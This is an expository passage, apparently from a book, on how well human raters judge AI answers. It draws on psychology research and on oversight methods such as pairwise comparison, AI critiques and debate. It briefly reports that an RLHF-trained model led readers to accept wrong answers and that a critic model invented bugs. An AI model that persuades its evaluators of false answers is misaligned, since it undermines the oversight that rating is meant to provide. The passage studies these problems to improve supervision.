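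Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's experiments with 403 people. In the dinnerware experiment, the gap between the prices people gave when judging the sets separately was 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in the original. A later conference abstract on the work, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), adds that the evidence for the reversal in side-by-side judgements was weaker, so the error is better established than its correction by side-by-side judgement.

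Pairwise comparison, in which raters see two AI answers side by side, should correct the errors that seeing both answers exposes. A rater who sees one answer may not notice that it leaves out a blood test, but she will notice if the other answer mentions one. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters usually rejected padded answers when they could see a version without the padding.

Comparing two answers draws a rater's attention to every visible difference, including headings and tone. Hsee describes two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and a perfect cover. People who saw only one dictionary valued the perfect copy more highly. People who saw both preferred the larger one, which they could do because the number of entries was listed next to the condition of the cover. A rater isn't shown how accurate each answer is. If both seem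 equally sound, she can judge them only by style, which the comparison makes more noticeable.

People can also miss the relation that matters even when they compare two things directly. Kahneman and colleagues had participants hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. With the other hand, they did the same and then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by one degree. A substantial majority chose to repeat the longer trial. They knew it was longer and remembered that it had ended less painfully, but they hadn't realised that it contained all of the shorter one.

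Comparing two answers helps a rater most when they contradict each other, because at least one must be wrong. Suppose an AI system names the wrong drug in 30% of its answers. If its errors are independent, exactly one of two answers is wrong in 42% of pairs, and both are wrong in 9%. If the system makes the same mistake every time it gets the same question, the two answers never disagree, so both are wrong in 30% of pairs and comparing them gives the rater no warning. Pairs from different systems are more useful, as long as the systems don't share their errors.

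Side-by-side judgements may also be a bad guide to what users will like. Hsee imagines a critic who reads two versions of a novel and recommends the one that readers, who will see only one, would enjoy less. Chatbot users likewise tend to see one answer at a time. The difference between the two settings hardly matters for accuracy, since whether an answer is true doesn't depend on what is shown beside it.

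### When can experts trust their first impression?

Some people need no correction because their intuitive answer is right. The psychologist Gary Klein studied such people, among them fire commanders who gave the right orders without comparing alternatives. He and Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting mistakes, set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) argues that people can develop reliable intuitions only if their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they get enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

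Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found cues that were missing from the medical literature, a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults. Share prices offer no such cues, because traders would already have acted on any useful public information.

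Feedback can also reinforce mistaken judgements. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Raters often lack useful feedback. A rater comparing answers about two drugs, for example, can't learn which features go with being right if she never finds out which drug was safer. If she hears only whether other raters agreed with her, she will learn what they like. Raters' judgements could even reinforce themselves. If raters reward firm wording, the developer's next model will use more of it, including in its good answers, and raters will have more reason to associate firm wording with good answers. The cues they learn also go out of date, because a new model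 may make different mistakes from the one they practised on.

Some raters do get quick feedback. A programmer who runs the code she is rating finds out within minutes whether it works. But Kahneman and Klein point out that a professional can be skilled in one part of a job and not in another. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, the programmer may be good at judging whether code runs but bad at judging whether it will be easy to maintain in three years.

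Forecasters' tasks differ in the same way. Someone who predicts benchmark scores a few months ahead soon sees the result and may learn from it, as Todd did when he reviewed his own forecasts, but a prediction of when AI will take over all occupations can't be checked for decades. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which highly educated specialists did no better at long range than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that such forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. Their conclusion may be too strong for AI, where some trends have been fairly regular, but it is a good reason to distrust anyone's intuition about a date in the 2040s.

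Confidence doesn't show which intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman and Klein argue that people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, so flimsy, redundant evidence makes them overconfident. A forecaster who sees five benchmarks rise because of the same improvement may become overconfident, and so may a rater who reads an AI answer that makes one false claim in three different ways.

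Experts are also inconsistent, and a simple formula fitted to an expert's judgements can remove the inconsistency while keeping the expert's other errors. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose 861 patients from personality tests, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, almost every formula was more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it applied the same rule every time. A reward model is fitted to raters' judgements in much the same way, and it also keeps the errors they share.

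### Does it help to answer before seeing the AI's answer?

One way to make people think for themselves is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think?*, tested this design and two others, in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. The 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Together, the three designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing them the advice with an explanation. The comparison doesn't show how much answering first would achieve by itself.

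People least liked the designs that most reduced their overreliance. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy thinking, a trait on Kahneman's list. A company that introduced such a design could therefore expect complaints, and might see the smallest improvement in the raters who needed it most.

The bat-and-ball experiments suggest that people defend answers they have produced themselves, so answering before seeing an AI's output should make them less willing to accept its corrections. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. Answering first can therefore keep people from adopting an AI's errors, but it is most useful when the person knows enough to give a good first answer, unlike the rater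 with the cardiology question.

### Can AI critiques help raters find mistakes?

A critique can give raters the two things they most often lack, a reason for doubt and the relevant fact. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to criticise code. Contractors inserted mistakes into programs and described them, so the researchers knew where those mistakes were. For naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's code, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, as well as hundreds of errors in training examples that raters had called flawless.

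The critic also invented bugs, and McAleese and colleagues warn that these could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The model is now old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current critics, but any critic that sometimes raises false alarms could mislead people in the same way.

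Suppose that 20 of 100 programs are faulty, and that a critic objects to 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. It will object to 16 faulty programs and 24 sound ones, so most of its objections will be false. A rater can find 16 of the 20 faulty programs by checking each objection. If she believes every objection instead, she will also reject 24 sound programs, because she is judging whether the critic objected, which is easier than judging whether the program is correct.

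What an assistant shows the rater therefore matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate overall at checking facts in AI answers. But people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Evidence makes the original question easier for raters to answer, whereas a verdict lets them answer an easier question instead.

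### Does a debate help a judge find the truth?

In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. A single persuasive model has no such opponent, which may be part of why the readers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted so many wrong answers from a model trained with RLHF.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested debates between people about a story that the judge couldn't read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time with the debates and 60% without help.

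These debates suited the method unusually well because the answer was in a text that the debaters could quote. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a computer marked the genuine quotations, so a judge could rely on some facts without trusting either side. In an earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people did about as well without the arguments as with them.

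In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a harder case, COVID-19 claims about which people already had strong opinions. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics, whose first answers were more often wrong.

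If the rater read a debate about the two heart drugs, she would at least learn that the confident answer was open to dispute. If one side quoted a warning about failing kidneys from one drug's official label, she could look it up and settle the matter. But if each side cited a different clinical trial, she would have to decide which trial was better, and she might choose the side that sounded surer.
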